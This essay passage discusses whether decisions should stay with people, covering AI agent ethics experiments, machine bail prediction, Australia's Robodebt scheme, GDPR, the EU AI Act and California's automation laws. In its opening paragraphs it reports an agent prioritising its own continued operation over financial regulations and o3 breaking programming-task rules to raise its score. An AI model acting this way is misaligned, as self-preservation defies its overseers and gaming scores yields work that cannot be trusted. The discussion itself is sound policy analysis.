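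*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) gave agents ethical dilemmas in simulated finance and health care. In one transcript, an agent put its own continued operation ahead of financial regulations and the integrity of the financial system. That would be a strange choice for a utilitarian, who would give the agent's own interests no special weight. But the researchers chose this one transcript to illustrate a type of failure, so it cannot show how common that failure is.

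A better experiment would separate the two senses of "utilitarian". Suppose a council has an agent schedule carers' home visits and scores it on the number of people helped. One client is a dying woman, and ending her long visits would free enough time to help three other people. The experimenter runs the task with and without her comfort in the score, varies how many people would benefit from ending her visits, and rewords the instructions each time.

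| What the agent does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ends her visits whenever the total benefit is greater, even when the score includes her comfort | It is utilitarian in the strict sense |
| Ends her visits only when the score omits her comfort | It is narrow in the loose sense, as Neisser expected |
| Continues her visits or consults the council, even at a cost to its score | It takes account of more than its score, contrary to Neisser's expectation |
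| Changes its decision when only the wording changes | It has no stable rule of either kind |

The first result would worry Hampshire and Williams most, because adding the woman's comfort to the score would not protect her. The questionnaires give some reason to doubt that models would behave this way, since most of those tested rejected instrumental harm. The second result is more plausible, because o3 broke the rules of programming tasks to raise its score. The same model could reject torture in a questionnaire and still end the woman's visits because its score did not count her comfort.

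## Should some decisions stay with people however able machines become?

The council in that example could also refuse to let any machine decide whose visits to end, even one that had passed every test. Weizenbaum would probably have supported the refusal on principle. McCarthy would have asked how well the machine did the job. Moor would have asked the same, because he thought the only decisions people should keep for themselves were those about their basic goals.

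People usually defend keeping some decisions with humans on grounds of accuracy, accountability or dignity. The accuracy argument is that a person is more likely to decide correctly, so it no longer applies once machines are good enough. The accountability argument is that someone must be able to give reasons, hear an appeal and take the blame, so a better machine helps only if an official still answers for what it does. The dignity argument is that a machine's verdict wrongs the person it concerns even when it is correct, so improving the machine's results makes no difference.

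### Predicting who will come back to court

The best evidence for handing a serious decision to a machine comes from bail. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, treated this as a prediction problem, because the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. They used records of hundreds of thousands of cases in New York City, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Their program learned to predict this from facts such as the defendant's age, the charge and any criminal record.

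Such a program is hard to compare with a judge. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges release more people than others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them fail to return. A strict judge with a similar 100 releases 80, and 15 fail to return. The program ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and jails the riskiest ten. That leaves 80 free, the same number as under the strict judge, and the court has records of what each of them did. If seven of the ten were among those who failed to return, 11 failures remain, about a quarter fewer than under the strict judge.

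In one of the study's simulations, crime could have fallen by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number of people in jail, or the number in jail could have fallen by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. If judges had been jailing 200 of every 1,000 defendants, a 41.9 per cent cut would mean jailing about 116. The study mainly measured crime in New York by failure to appear in court, but Kleinberg and colleagues reported that every category of crime fell, including violent crime.

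Other research suggests that the advantage is not limited to New York. An earlier experiment had found that lay people predicted reoffending as well as statistical algorithms did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated it and got nearly the same result, but the algorithms did better on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. This is closer to a courtroom, where judges seldom learn promptly what became of each defendant.

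### What the judge may have wanted

Kleinberg and colleagues warned that judges may care about things the program does not predict, and called the resulting error omitted-payoff bias. Suppose a judge releases a man because he looks after his disabled mother, though he is fairly likely to miss his court date, and jails another man whose risk is slightly lower. A comparison that counts only missed court dates will record this as a mistake, although the judge may have done it deliberately. The early critics also complained that machines left out things people care about, but here the omission makes the judge look worse than he is.

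The researchers tested the two omissions that seemed most likely, violent crime and racial inequality. The program also reduced violent crime, and it could cut racial disparities while keeping its other gains. These results answer both concerns well, but researchers can test only what someone has recorded, and court files may not mention the mother. The judge may instead have had no such reason and simply misjudged the risk. Researchers cannot always tell from the study which explanation is correct.

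The program's predictions also leave open how many people to jail. Society could use them to reduce crime, jail fewer people, or do some of each, and they do not determine which is better. Moor would have left that choice to people because it puts one basic value before another. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity could go further and ask whether a court should jail anyone because people with similar records often failed to return. Replacing the program with a judge would not answer this objection, since it also applies to a judge who relies on a defendant's record.

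The simulated gains also assume that courts follow the program. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, an article on medical software, describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases, some with an estimate of the defendant's risk. It reports that the estimates lowered the chance of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent. The judges' discretion did not protect the poorer defendants. Keeping a person in charge may therefore lose some of the program's benefit and add new unfairness.

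### How Robodebt made a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is strong recent evidence against automated decisions about people. The government designed it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010. According to Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, the scheme started as a pilot in early 2015 and went through several versions until late 2019.

The scheme relied on a mismatch between two sets of records. A person's benefit depended on their earnings each fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year.

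1. The tax office supplied the amount that employers said they had paid the person during the year.
2. A computer compared this with the income the person had declared to the welfare department.
3. If the tax office's figure was higher and nothing explained the difference, the system divided the year's income equally among its 26 fortnights.
4. It worked out the benefit due on that average income and treated anything above it as a debt.

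An invented case with simplified rules shows the effect. Mia, a student, gets a benefit of $500 a fortnight when she has no work. She can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She spends 16 fortnights on the benefit and correctly declares that she earned nothing. She then comes off the benefit and works for ten fortnights at $2,600 each, earning $26,000 for the year.

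| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on the benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in each payment | $0 | $450 |
| Benefit due for 16 fortnights | $8,000 | $800 |
| Debt | $0 | $7,200 |

Mia owes nothing, but the system bills her $7,200. The same calculation would be right for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it. Averaging is therefore an accurate proxy only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who reported to the later inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits do not have steady earnings. Averaging is especially likely to give wrong results for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

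The department's comparison of records found 866,857 possible overpayments for three financial years, according to extracts from the official report that Self-Employed Australia published. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme covered more than 440,000 people, many of them among the country's poorest. The newspaper also links the policy to several suicides. The government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. After a further settlement in 2025, total redress came to about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in debts that the government cancelled or refunded.

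The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Holmes had expected to discover how such an unreliable method became government policy. According to her preface in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public interest.

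### The machine, the rule or the officials

The computer did what the rule required. A clerk working by hand would have calculated the same $7,200 for Mia, and the scheme's first version was called the PAYG Manual Intervention Process, which suggests that the rule did not depend on full automation. (PAYG, or "pay as you go", is the income tax that employers deduct from wages.) Samuel could fairly have said that the computer's output came entirely from what officials had put in.

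Automation still made a difference, because it removed the labour cost of each case. If a clerk needed two hours to check each of the 866,857 mismatches, the whole set would take about 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for roughly a thousand people. A department that had to pay for those hours would have chosen its cases more carefully. A clerk might also have telephoned Mia's employer and learned that she had worked for only ten fortnights. Johnson and Kobler wanted this kind of human processing between a mechanised system and the people it affects.

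But people were in charge of the scheme as a whole, and they did not stop it. The Independent reports the Commission's finding that officials pressed ahead although they knew the scheme was unlawful. The ombudsman, the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal did not hinder it either. An extract from the Commission's report, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), contrasts two attitudes to welfare policy. One accepts that many citizens will need income support at some point, while the other treats recipients as a cost to reduce. If the aim is to save money, a method that overstates debts looks successful for as long as people pay. The scheme's narrowness therefore began with a purpose that people chose well before anyone ran the program.

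The rule directly caused the false debts, officials were responsible for adopting and keeping it, and the computer let them apply it to hundreds of thousands of people. Robodebt is good evidence against letting an untested rule act on people without checks. It is much weaker evidence against delegating to able machines, because the rule would have failed the tests that McCarthy and Moor asked for. If the department had checked the averaged incomes against the payslips of a few hundred recipients, it would have found the fault.

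Weizenbaum feared that nobody would be responsible for what a machine decided. In this case, ministers and officials had been legally responsible all along, but it took years to establish what each of them had done. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report, *Operation Myrtleford*, appeared in March 2026, some eleven years after the pilot began. An opinion piece in Independent Australia, *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, complained that the anti-corruption commission had heard its 39 witnesses in private, and that reports of its conclusions all but cleared two of the most senior people involved. Accountability therefore takes more than having a person to blame. Mia would have needed someone who could look at her payslips and cancel the debt that week.

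### What people are willing to accept

Public attitudes suggest that people want more than accuracy. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked machines making these decisions, partly because they thought machines can neither fully think nor feel. In two of the studies, the aversion remained even when the machine's decision turned out well, so fear of mistakes cannot be the only cause.

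Bigman and Gray also tried three ways to make machines more acceptable. They limited the machine to advising a person, made it seem more able to have experiences, or made it seem more expert. Some of these showed promise, but the aversion was difficult to eliminate.

Later research qualifies this picture. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* discusses work by Laakasuo suggesting that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey an order for the sake of a patient's autonomy. If that finding is reliable, people do not always prefer the human, and their reactions depend on which decision the machine makes. Familiarity may matter too, because people are more willing to let computers do a job they have already seen computers do.

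These results are of limited use in deciding whether people are right to object. The participants in 2018 were reacting to descriptions of machines, years before many people asked language models for moral advice. If they objected because machines cannot think, their objection should weaken as machines appear to think better, but an objection that machines cannot feel might last much longer. Weizenbaum would not have been reassured if the aversion disappeared, because he thought getting used to such machines would itself do harm.

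### A right to a human in European law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. However, an organisation may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, and has the right to express a view and contest the decision.

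Suppose a bank's program refuses a man a loan because it has confused him with a debtor of the same name. He can ask for an employee with the power to reconsider the decision. This right rests mainly on accountability, since it lets him challenge the outcome. The article's right not to be subject to the decision at all sounds more like a protection of dignity, but the exceptions weaken it. Weizenbaum did not think a patient's consent would make it acceptable for a machine to act as a psychiatrist.

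The word "solely" also creates a possible loophole when a person merely signs what the program recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The EU's AI Act gives more detail on how people should supervise a machine. Article 14 requires the makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as programs that rank job applicants or assess who is entitled to public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses,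 and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 rests mostly on accuracy and safety, because its stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That reasoning assumes that an overseer will catch the machine's errors. The paper on medical software casts doubt on this assumption. A program that helped pathologists tell types of liver cancer apart improved their accuracy when it was right but reduced it when it was wrong, so they accepted some of its mistakes. The Act's preamble comes closer to Weizenbaum's rule by stating that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. The preamble gives no level of accuracy at which this would change.

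A law aimed at artificial intelligence can miss the sort of crude calculation that harmed so many Australians. The AI Act might not have covered Robodebt, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR would fit the scheme better because it applies to even simple automated processing, though a government can authorise that processing by law.

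### California's rule on firing

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It forbids employers to rely only on an automated system when they discipline or fire an employee, but they may rely on one "primarily" if a person corroborates the result. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the law applies from 1 July 2027 and carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

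National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of corroboration. A program flags an employee as often absent based on her timecards. A reviewer checks her file and finds that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer cannot use the program's output against her. If the file supports the output, the employer can fire her. It must then tell her in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, and name someone she can contact. She can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

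The check on the file is for accuracy, and the notice and the contact are for accountability. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, defended it on similar grounds, and his office cited troubling errors by automated systems, including mistaken firings. The rule has little to do with dignity, since a machine may still propose firing someone, and the proposal stands if the records support it. Employees cannot sue under the law themselves, so they depend on the state's labour commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce it.

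Newsom had vetoed a broader bill of the same name in 2025. That version also covered decisions such as hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors as well as employees (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports Newsom's objection that it would have required businesses to give notice for using "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought it might stop companies from using automated tools to reward good workers. The objection has some force, because staff who get the same notice about everything from a scheduling program to a dismissal will learn to ignore notices. But a program that never recommends someone for promotion can also seriously damage a career, and the 2026 law does not cover promotion decisions.

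On the same day, Newsom also signed AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgement of a licensed professional, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. Licensing supports accuracy, because professionals must pass examinations, and accountability, because patients can complain to the licensing body. Such a rule could keep doctors in charge of diagnosis even after programs had become better at it, which Moor would have opposed.
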